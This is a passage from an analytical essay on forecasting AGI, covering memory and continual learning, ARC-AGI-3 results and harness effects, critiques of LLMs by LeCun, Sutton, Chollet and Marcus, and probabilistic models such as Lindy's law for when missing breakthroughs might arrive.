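Making the context window larger helps, but it is a substitute for memory that takes a lot of computation. In a standard transformer, attention compares every token with every other, so ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Hassabis prefers a more efficient window that stores "just the important things", as he thinks the brain does.

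Developers also use retrieval. The software saves notes or documents outside the model, searches them when a question comes in, and copies the best matches into the context window. This works well for recorded facts that the search can find, but less well when the relevant information was never recorded or doesn't resemble the question.

Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions" because the methods use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. Under their definition of AGI, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 score zero for long-term memory storage. The memory tests include recalling the end of a novel draft from the previous day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. They think long contexts will fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information, and describe memory storage as perhaps the most significant bottleneck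 on the way to AGI.

The zero score is now old, since Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) does not test newer models, but recalculates the scores of the same two using averages that do not let strengths make up for a serious weakness. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a system with nine perfect abilities and no memory would score zero instead of 90%. In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), Reynolds similarly doubts that a system that cannot retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent.

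A current AI product that keeps good notes could probably pass some of the memory tests, such as repeating a grocery list from the day before. In preparing for AGI, the result matters more than the method. A system that did a year of competent research using a notebook would have the same effects as one that did it with a better memory.

### What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show about memory

ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest evidence that engineering can make up for weak memory, at least within one task. The first models tested, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, scored only 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also scoring poorly.

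The cause was partly the software around the model, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains. After each move, the standard software deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them, but it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part.

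OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from earlier moves, and when the history grew too long, it used compaction, which replaces old material with a summary. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger difference in September. At maximum reasoning effort, it scored 62.7% with the standard software and 98.6% with its reasoning preserved, a gap of about 36 points. The gap was wider at every lower effort level, and with reasoning set to "none", the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%. The often-quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. Preserving its earlier work also made Astra cheaper to run.

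The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that the weights were the same in both cases and that the difference came from the surrounding software. This is a fair objection to crediting the model alone with the 99.9%, but a weaker one to the claim that AI systems can do the task, because companies deploy models together with software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 improved similarly with software from Strands Agents, from 30.16% to 99.95%, though that figure comes from the software's own developers.

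ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward any notes it chooses. People who must rely on notes learn to write down what they will need. Astra often did this well, but it performed better with its reasoning intact.

What Astra learned in one game also did not change its weights. The consultancy Forrester writes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that "the learning dies with the run." Better software solved the problem of remembering what happened earlier in a game, but ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a system that has played for a year becomes better at learning new games, as a person might.

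### Continual learning

Developers could in principle keep training a model so that it learns from use, but they leave it "kind of frozen", as Hassabis said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (Mathrubhumi, *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science*, 2026). The main reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

A network with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and calculates:

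output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The network has been trained to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and its weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Now a developer trains it on one new fact, that the input (1, 0) should give 3. The network outputs 1, which is too low, so the training algorithm raises w₁. It does not change w₂, because x₂ is zero and w₂ had no effect on the error. Training stops at w₁ = 3, where the new answer is right, but the old input (1, 1) now gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

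The network had room for both facts, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would get both right. It forgot the old one because the algorithm measured only the error on the new one. An LLM has billions of weights, and many of them contribute to many skills, so training it on one company's accounts could make it worse at an unrelated skill, such as French.

A simple remedy is replay, mixing old examples into the new training. In the example above, alternating between the two facts would lead the network to weights that satisfy both. Developers can do this when they train a new version of a model, but it is an inefficient way to learn from each conversation because they would have to store suitable examples of everything worth keeping and retrain on them repeatedly.

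Another approach is to change only a few weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model includes a large table of memory slots, of which any given input uses only a few. When the model learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. After ordinary training on new facts, the model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. With their method it fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

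They also tested LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and the score fell by 71%. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested that a module of this type, continually adjusted, might serve as long-term memory. The result suggests that the simplest version of their idea would not work, although a better-designed module might. Even an 11% loss is too much for a system that has to learn every day. If each round of learning erased 11% of what remained, less than a third would be left after ten rounds.

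A related problem is that a network trained for a long time on changing tasks can lose its plasticity, the ability to learn anything new. In a 2023 study, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear network. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but also keeps resetting a small fraction of the units that contribute least, which gives the network a steady supply of fresh units. In their experiments, networks trained this way kept learning well.

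Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2023 results do not establish this, because they show that a network can keep learning new tasks, not that it remembers old ones, and the networks were far smaller than an LLM. Sutton also doubts that LLMs are the right starting point, whereas Hassabis wants to add continual learning to them.

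Hassabis points to AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, as evidence that AI can keep building on what it has learned. He told Kantrowitz that nobody knows whether such methods will work outside games, where there is no clear score and the rules can change. Google has begun to personalise its assistant by putting the user's data into the context window, but Hassabis wants a technique that changes the model itself over time. In January he said this "has not been cracked yet".

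Of his five candidates, continual learning is the most plausible missing breakthrough. More compute alone does not stop new training from overwriting old skills, and a longer context does not change the weights. But AGI may not require continual learning. Developers already release new models every few months, and each can include what they learned from the last. Between releases, notes and compaction may be enough for most cognitive work. They are least likely to be enough for skills that are hard to put into words, such as an experienced manager's sense of which projects are in trouble.

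If developers need continual learning, it could be a smaller advance than the transformer. A method like sparse memory finetuning would keep the transformer and add a new component and a new kind of training, much as reasoning training added a stage after pretraining. Companies could then keep using most of their existing models, chips and software. In that case, Hassabis would be right about what was missing, but perhaps wrong about how large a breakthrough it would take.

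## The view that AGI needs a different kind of system

Hassabis wants to add to LLMs, but some researchers think they are the wrong base for AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, urged computer vision researchers in September 2026 to stop studying LLMs, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Gary Marcus also want a different system, though each has a different one in mind. All four accept that LLMs are useful, but they doubt that a network trained mainly on human text can develop into one that handles everything people can.

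In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question mentioned neither LLMs nor a date, though people often cite the result as a verdict on LLMs. Someone who expected AGI in 2030 from an LLM with continual learning added could have given the same answer as someone who expected a replacement for deep learning in 2080.

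"Current approaches" also meant something different then, when reasoning models were about six months old. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam has since risen from 8% to 74%. Respondents who took the phrase to mean larger pretraining runs may still be right, because models without reasoning training have improved slowly. Those who already counted reasoning training as a current approach have more reason to reconsider.

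### Learning from sight instead of text

LeCun's case begins with the amount of data. He estimates that the public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens, or 10^14 bytes, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read. A child's optic nerves have about two million fibres, each of which carries roughly one byte per second. A four-year-old who has been awake for 11 hours a day has had about 16,000 hours of this:

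2,000,000 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

By LeCun's count, a four-year-old has received as much data as all that text contains. The transcript in 雷峰网 gives 60,000 waking hours, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours in total, so he probably said 16,000.

Bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gets from data, since what we see changes little from one moment to the next. Sight also can't be strictly necessary, because children born blind grow up intelligent. LeCun's comparison of how fast people and machines learn is more persuasive. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of recorded driving still cannot build a car that drives itself everywhere. LeCun thinks the teenager learns so quickly because of a good model of the physical world, built up mostly by watching it.

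He also thinks the method behind LLMs will not produce such a model. An LLM chooses from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 tokens and can give each one a probability. Video has too many possible frames to list this way. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits.

A developer could instead train the model to make one best guess for each pixel, but then it averages over the possible futures. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, so that a certain pixel will be either white (1) or black (0). The guess p with the smallest expected squared error is the one that minimises

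½(1 − p)² + ½p²

The answer is p = ½, a grey smear that will never appear in the real video. Modern video generators avoid the smear by producing one plausible future instead of the average. LeCun objects that they still have to fill in details nobody can predict. For example, if a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame may depend on whether someone off camera walks in.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns each image into a short list of numbers. Another predicts the next list from the current one and a planned action. Training compares the predicted list with the real one and never compares pixels, so the encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable. But an encoder that produced the same list for every image would make prediction perfect and useless, so developers add a penalty, with a weight λ, for lists that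 vary too little:

loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, used this approach to build a small model that controls robots. The model receives a picture of the goal and proposes several sequences of actions. It predicts where each would lead and adjusts them to end closer to the goal. Then it carries out the first few steps of the best sequence and looks again. On ten simulated tasks it reached the goal 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for *LeWorldModel* (2026), an earlier JEPA model that LeCun helped to develop. The goal was usually 25 steps away. When it was 100 steps away, on four of the tasks, their model succeeded 46.2% of the time and the older one 10.9%.

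These are large improvements for a model with only 17 million parameters, but planning 100 small movements is much easier than clearing a dinner table. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to work on such systems at a new company, AMI. It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMI aims to build AI that understands the physical world as a child or an animal does.

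LLMs such as Fable 5.2 have begun to do well at controlling simulated robots, a kind of task LeCun expected them to fail. In September he had asked for more, namely a general-purpose household robot and a car that can drive anywhere. Those are fair tests of his view, and nobody has passed them with an LLM or JEPA. But they partly test physical skill, and a system could match people at cognitive work without it.

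### A world too large to learn in advance

Sutton would object even to a model trained on every video ever recorded. The big world hypothesis, which he holds with Khurram Javed, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, as Sequoia Capital summarises it. The world contains many other agents, each as complicated as the one trying to understand it, so no agent can model the world completely. Agents have to rely on approximations and keep changing them.

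An agent that can store only one number shows why. Suppose it has to predict a temperature that stays at 10 degrees for a month and then at 20 degrees for a month. If it must choose the number in advance, its best choice is 15, which is wrong by five degrees every day. If it can keep learning, it needs no extra memory and will be wrong for only a few days after the change.

Sutton concludes that intelligence requires learning from one's own experience, in pursuit of a goal, without a separate training phase. "All learning is continual," he says. He objects that LLMs get most of their knowledge from people. He doesn't object to using a lot of compute, and he argued in "The Bitter Lesson" for methods that take advantage of it. He and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because a simulator is much smaller than the world.

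The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this last claim, because developers train models for mathematics largely on the models' own attempts. But mathematics is unusually easy to simulate, since a proof checker applies the subject's actual rules, whereas a simulated company would leave out most of what happens in a real one. Sutton's argument is therefore weak for closed subjects such as mathematics and much stronger for work that involves other people.

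He estimates that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab, his company with Javed, hopes to build the rest in the form of a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. The lab is new, and the main published evidence for its approach is still the results from continual backpropagation in small networks.

### Learning new skills efficiently

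Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks most tests measure the wrong thing. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system turns what it already knows and a limited amount of experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By this standard, a program that needs millions of practice games to play superb chess may not be very intelligent.

LeCun agrees that speed of learning is what counts, but he would drop the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that human intelligence is not general. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, who seems brilliant at chess only because other people are worse, and whom an ordinary computer can easily beat. Hassabis has replied that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.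 Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are probably right that human brains are specialised, but this makes little difference to preparing for AGI. A system that did everything people do would transform the economy either way. The robot results for Fable 5.2 are now a notable counterexample to their related claim that specialised systems tend to beat general ones.

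Chollet favours program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that explains the examples it has seen. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. A program such as "reflect the picture, then colour the largest shape red" can be checked against every pair. The number of possible programs is enormous, so Chollet would use a neural network to suggest which ones to try. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to develop this approach.

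Progress on his benchmarks has been much faster than he and his colleagues expected. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. ARC Prize also reviewed 160 recorded games of ARC-AGI-3 played by the first models, and found that the models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. By September, only a few months after the benchmark's release, Astra was solving nearly every game.

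According to The Decoder, Chollet argued at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that any true AGI would eventually solve the benchmark, since ordinary people can. It doesn't follow that any system that solves it is an AGI, as ARC Prize said at the time. This reply is consistent, but Astra's result still counts against the idea that LLMs are bad at acquiring skills. ARC Prize built the benchmark to measure that ability, and Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person to learn the games.

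Astra was much less efficient in other ways. Its best run cost about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 attempts. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity equivalent of a person's brain activity during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Critics can still say that LLMs learn wastefully, although the cost is falling. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card.

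### Combining networks with symbols

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks need to work with symbolic methods, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit facts. For example, a few lines of code can add any two numbers, but a network trained to do addition may fail on numbers much longer than those in its training examples. Marcus also wants AI to build long-term models of a changing world and store them in reliable memory.

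In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus gave a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift and an 80% chance that symbols will have to be part of the solution. Scott Alexander had given 60% and 34%. Marcus thought there was less than a 20% chance of reaching AGI by scaling existing kinds of neural network alone.

Whether he was right depends on what counts as a paradigm shift. Marcus suggested that the term should include using an LLM as one component of a larger system that can read and write symbolic statements in a memory. Many of today's agents fit this description, including Astra when it wrote its own programs to model ARC-AGI-3 games. Frieder's agents solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by writing and testing programs. On ARC-AGI-3, they keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and nobody trains their weights on the test games.

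There is also evidence that a separate symbolic system can help a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a system with no neural network that scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53%, more than either system alone.

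But LLMs that write their own programs have scored far higher than that. Marcus seems to have been right that AI would benefit from symbols, and his opponents seem to have been right that a neural network could learn to produce them. The symbolic tools are mostly ordinary software, and the LLM decides what code to write and when to run it. If this combination counts as a different kind of system, developers already have one. Otherwise, the results are evidence that LLMs need less replacing than Marcus thought.

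He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 were simply a larger GPT-3 and could answer subtle questions about whole novels and films. Developers have added so much to the GPT-3 recipe that nobody is likely to run this test.

### The case against AGI by 2032

In 2025, Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, used arguments like these to put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, an unusually confident forecast. It applies to AGI that learns from as few examples as people do and is at least as reliable, adaptable and creative as they are, so a system that needed far more training to do the same work would not qualify.

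Bouchard argues that AGI requires solving six research problems on which LLMs have made no progress: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. In this view, high benchmark scores prove little, because developers prefer tasks that LLMs can partly do and that software can grade. Bouchard considers real work a better test and cites a METR study in which an AI assistant made programmers 19% less productive. Some later paradigm may succeed, but Bouchard thinks it could not go from first idea to working AGI by 2032. The researcher Steven Byrnes disputes this last claim.

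Events have overtaken several of the supporting facts.

| Bouchard's claim in 2025 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| LLMs had made no novel scientific discovery | AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and other open conjectures |
| An LLM would fail at a video game it had never seen | Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games |
| Nobody had much incentive to build benchmarks where LLMs stay near zero | ARC Prize built one, and the best score went from below 1% to 99.9% within months |
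| GPT-5 was not much of an improvement, and scaling was running out of steam | The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150 to 174 in the 15 months after GPT-5 |

One of the other conjectures was the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved it. The model also finished the game Pokémon FireRed, but that is weaker evidence than ARC-AGI-3 because people have written so much about Pokémon online.

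Bouchard's doubts about automatically graded tests have held up better, since even the top models on Epoch's index fell short when Epoch tried them on real work. Continual learning remains unsolved, and pretraining still takes trillions of tokens. But the claim that LLMs have made no progress on generalisation is no longer tenable.

### Whether LLMs could invent their successors

Even if LLMs cannot become AGI, they might help researchers invent a system that can. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives reasons to think they can't help in this way. People choose the problem, the architecture, the training data and the measure of success, and the machine only adjusts its parameters. Roitblat calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". Someone still has to invent the methods that would produce general intelligence, and he thinks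 this takes a kind of insight that present models lack.

His main example is a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover it if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. One could try millions of arrangements, or notice that every domino covers one black square and one red. The missing corners were the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement will work.

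A series of small improvements cannot lead to the idea that solves an insight problem, because people can't tell whether they are getting closer until they have it. Roitblat thinks inventing general intelligence is a problem of this type. He grants that an LLM can repeat the chessboard solution because it has read it, but says that it could not solve an insight problem whose answer nobody knows.

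The results of 2026 refute that last claim. Nobody had known how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis was new. Roitblat also warns that the fact that a system solved a problem does not show how it did so. This is a good reason not to assume that the models think as mathematicians do, but an invention is just as useful however the system found it.

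A narrower version of his argument is harder to dismiss. People chose those problems, and each had a precise statement and a definite test of success, whereas researchers looking for a new paradigm have to decide what to look for. They can test some ideas quickly by trying a new architecture on small models and measuring the loss, but small tests could be misleading for methods that show their value only at great scale. Present systems can probably supply many of the parts of a successor, but nobody has shown that they can choose the right direction without people.

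### Whether a different system means a long wait

Critics of LLMs often move from "AGI needs a different system" to "AGI is far off". The second statement does not follow from the first. The chance of AGI by 2032 can be written as

P = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the chance that present methods are enough to build AGI. If they are, a is the chance that they produce it by 2032. If they are not, b is the chance that someone finds a different system and builds AGI with it by 2032.

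If a sceptic sets s at 20% and a at 50%, the chance of AGI by 2032 is 14% when b is 5% and 34% when b is 30%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how much the forecast depends on b. For someone certain that LLMs will fail, s is zero and the forecast equals b.

The arguments of LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Marcus are mostly about s. To forecast a long wait, they would also need evidence that new systems take a long time to find and develop, and their disagreements don't provide it. Researchers are pursuing several replacements at once, including at least four approaches to world models by 雷峰网's count. Most of these will presumably fail, but AGI might need only one to work.

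Bouchard argues for a very low b, and the forecast of less than 0.1% depends on it. But Bouchard also writes that progress in basic science is hard to predict, and Roitblat says the same of the discoveries that AGI still requires. If they are right, the date of AGI is very uncertain in both directions, so it is hard to be almost sure that AGI will not come within seven years.

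## How long a missing breakthrough might take

If present methods are not enough, the date of AGI depends on how long researchers take to find what is missing and build a working system with it. Forecasters can base their estimates on only a handful of past discoveries, and the field has grown enormously since most of them. The estimates range from a few years to several decades.

### Forecasting from the time since the last advance

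In a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs cannot become AGI and estimates how long a replacement would take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something's remaining lifespan is probably about equal to its current age. The transformer is nine years old, so by this rule the next advance of that size should be about nine years away.

The rule has a simple derivation. Suppose a years have passed since the last advance and T years remain until the next. If today is a random moment in that interval, the share of it that has already passed, a/(a + T), is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than t years whenever that share is smaller than a/(a + t), so

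P(T > t) = a / (a + t)

With a = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%. The chance of a new advance is therefore 25% within three years and 50% within nine. Alexander gives both figures, along with a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within about five years. He points out that many people who expect LLMs to be enough think AGI will take about that long anyway, so the need for a new paradigm is no reason to expect AGI only in the distant future.

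The same formula also gives a 25% chance (9/36) that the next transformer-sized advance is more than 27 years away, which the essay doesn't mention.

| Size of the missing advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | Even chance within | 25% chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
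| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander does not apply the rule to reasoning training, but that row matters to anyone who thinks AGI needs only one more addition to LLMs. The forecast varies by a factor of eight depending on how large the missing advance is.

The landmark dates allow a rough check of the formula. In 1977, ten years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given an even chance of another advance by 1987 and a 23% chance of none before 2010, which is about when modern deep learning arrived. In 2016, six years later, it would have given only a 14% chance of an equal advance within a year, and the transformer came in 2017. Neither outcome refutes the formula, but it would be hard to refute because it allows for so many outcomes.

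Lindy's law also ignores everything except the passage of time. A common objection is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones should take longer. Alexander replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they mature, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to help them, so he expects the next advance to come sooner than the law predicts and calls it "a useful upper bound". But the law gives a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 27 years, which makes it a weak upper bound, and he doesn't estimate how much the extra researchers shorten the wait.

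The next big advance may also not be the one required for AGI. A new architecture could cut training costs tenfold and still leave models unable to learn from use. If only half of transformer-sized advances would supply the missing ability, the 25% chance within three years falls to roughly 13%.

Lindy's law is therefore most useful for challenging very confident forecasts. Anyone who thinks a new paradigm must be decades away has to explain why the chance of one within three years is far below 25%, and anyone counting on a quick discovery has to explain why they dismiss the chance that it will take more than 27 years.

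### Whether new paradigms arrive when old ones stall

Second, Alexander thinks new paradigms have proved useful when old ones stopped turning scale into results, and that companies will not risk much on a replacement while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs did stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried ideas they already had, after which progress would continue from where it stopped. In that case, forecasters could extrapolate from LLMs even if LLMs never became AGI themselves.

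Reasoning training fits this account well. It arrived in 2024, and models without it have since improved much more slowly than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several possible curves to four measures of AI progress and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. The new method more than offset any slowdown in progress from the old one. But reasoning training kept the transformer and the companies' existing models, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly they could replace either.

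The longest gap between the landmarks counts against the argument. Networks with several layers existed by 1967, but the methods that made large ones work well arrived around 2010, so stalled progress did not produce a new paradigm within months or even a few decades. Alexander could fairly answer that the field was small then and its computers were slow. That answer relies on today's money and chips rather than on any historical tendency for paradigms to arrive on time.

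LLM progress might also never visibly stall. LLMs could keep getting better at mathematics and programming for years while remaining unable to learn from use. Their scores would rise and companies would keep investing in them, so by Alexander's own reasoning the search for the missing method would have to wait, which could delay AGI.

How long a missing breakthrough takes depends on who is looking for it. Yarrow Bouchard, who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2032, argues that unusual basic research gets very little funding, and cites Richard Sutton, who has said that such research is hard to fund, though Sutton's own fame makes it easier for him. Since then, Yann LeCun's company has raised more than a billion dollars for an alternative to LLMs. Famous researchers can evidently find the money now, but an unknown researcher with a better idea might still struggle.

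### A model for an unknown number of breakthroughs

Both of Alexander's arguments concern a single advance, but AGI may need two or three. A simple model shows how much this matters. Its rates and probabilities are illustrative placeholders for a planner's own estimates.

Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of r a year, and that one breakthrough does not make the next any more or less likely. The number that arrive in T years then follows a Poisson distribution:

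P(exactly k) = (rT)^k · e^(−rT) / k!

If breakthroughs come at a rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average, the expected number in five years, rT, is 1. The chance of no breakthrough in that time is e^(−1), or 37%, so the chance of at least one is 63%. The chance of at least two is 26%, and the chance of at least three is 8%.

A planner who doesn't know how many breakthroughs are missing can average these figures. Suppose the planner is sure that something is missing and gives a 50% chance that it is one breakthrough, 30% that it is two and 20% that it is three. At 0.2 a year, the chance that researchers find all of them within five years is

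0.5 × 63% + 0.3 × 26% + 0.2 × 8% ≈ 41%

After the last breakthrough, developers would still have to build a working system. If that takes two years, AGI within five years requires all the breakthroughs to come within three.

| Breakthroughs needed | Found in 5 years, at 0.2 a year | Found in 5 years, at 0.4 a year | Found in 3 years, at 0.2 a year | Found in 3 years, at 0.4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
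| One | 63% | 86% | 45% | 70% |
| Two | 26% | 59% | 12% | 34% |
| Three | 8% | 32% | 2% | 12% |
| The planner's mixture | 41% | 68% | 27% | 47% |

If present methods fail, the planner's chance of AGI within five years, including the delay, is 27% at the lower rate and 47% at the higher one. A planner who gives present methods a 40% chance of being enough, and a 60% chance of producing AGI within five years if they are, would have an overall estimate of 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 27%, or about 40%, at the lower rate and about 52% at the higher one.

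Counting everything on the landmark list gives three advances in the 16 years after deep learning, which roughly matches the lower rate. If only the transformer counts, the rate is about 0.06 a year, and the chance of at least one such advance in three years is 17%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough.

The model counts breakthroughs from a single stream, which makes its probabilities too low because different teams can work on different problems at the same time. If AGI needs two particular advances and each separately has a 63% chance within five years, the chance of getting both is 0.63², or 40%, compared with 26% in the table. The model also counts every breakthrough as one that AGI needs, which makes its probabilities too high.

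It also treats the rate as known. A forecaster who is unsure of the rate can average over all possible rates, giving each rate r a weight of a·e^(−ar), so that low rates count for more than high ones. The chance of waiting longer than t years is then

∫₀^∞ a·e^(−ar) · e^(−rt) dr = a / (a + t)

This is Lindy's law again. It has a long tail because breakthroughs may be very rare, in which case the field was lucky to get the transformer when it did.

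Tom Davidson built an earlier and more careful model of this type in *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. He treated AI research since 1956 as a series of failed attempts to build AGI and asked how likely the next attempt was to succeed. In a simple version, the first year has a 1 in 300 chance of success, and after n failures the next year's chance is 1/(300 + n). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure from 2021 to 2036 gives a 363/379 chance that AGI isn't built in that period, and so about a 4% chance that it is. Davidson got higher figures when he counted researchers' work or compute instead of years, because both have grown quickly. His central estimate was 8% by 2036.

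Davidson's result has the same form as Lindy's law, with 363 in place of 9. The numbers differ mainly because Alexander starts from a recent success and asks when there will be another, while Davidson asks about AGI itself, which nobody had ever achieved. Davidson also deliberately left out any judgement of how close existing systems had come. That was a reasonable starting point in 2021, but it ignores most of what researchers have learned since.

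### From an obscure paper to AGI in seven years

The two-year delay in the model may be much too short. Bouchard and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued about this in 2025, after Bouchard wrote that a new paradigm was extremely unlikely to go from conception to working AGI within seven years. Byrnes also thinks LLMs will never become AGI, and his median date for AGI is somewhat later than 2032, so they disagreed mainly about how fast a successor to LLMs could develop.

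Byrnes pointed to LLMs as a precedent. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-5 in 2025, and in those seven years tasks that had seemed far out of reach became routine. He thought this made a 50% chance that the next paradigm would take seven years or less a sensible starting guess, though not a proven one. He asked what reason there was to go below 10%.

Bouchard answered that LLMs had not become AGI in those seven years. Even people with short forecasts expected LLMs to need another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen. Other examples give very different lengths of time. Backpropagation, the method that works out how to adjust each weight in a network, was invented in 1970, about 41 years before deep learning's first great success in image recognition.

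LeCun's estimate is better evidence for Bouchard's side. He published his plan for a new kind of AI in 2022, and in 2024 he said that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much more. That is at least twelve years from publication, and LeCun has good reason to be hopeful about his own plan. Sutton, who also published a plan in 2022, gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, though it is unclear whether he meant that anyone would have built it by then.

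Bouchard eventually described the seven-year claim as an intuition from watching the field. It may be right, but it has to support a forecast of well under 0.1%, and the history of LLMs makes such confidence hard to defend. The 41 years after 1970 included decades in which computers were too slow to train large networks, whereas someone who found a better method now could rent enough chips to test it within weeks.

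One of Bouchard's examples now counts against the argument. Bouchard proposed including the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in any serious test of machine intelligence, because people could solve them and the best AI systems scored below 30%. The winner of the 2026 competition solved more than 90% of them.

A planner also needs to know when the seven years start. If nobody has yet had the missing idea, a seven-year delay rules out AGI from a new paradigm before late 2033. But the idea may already be in a paper that few people have read, as LeCun's plan was in 2022. Byrnes argues that people will not take a new approach seriously until it does something impressive that LLMs cannot, and he guesses that AGI would then be zero to two years away. The model's two-year delay is plausible if it starts with that demonstration, but too short if it starts with the first paper.

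### How much AI speeds up AI research

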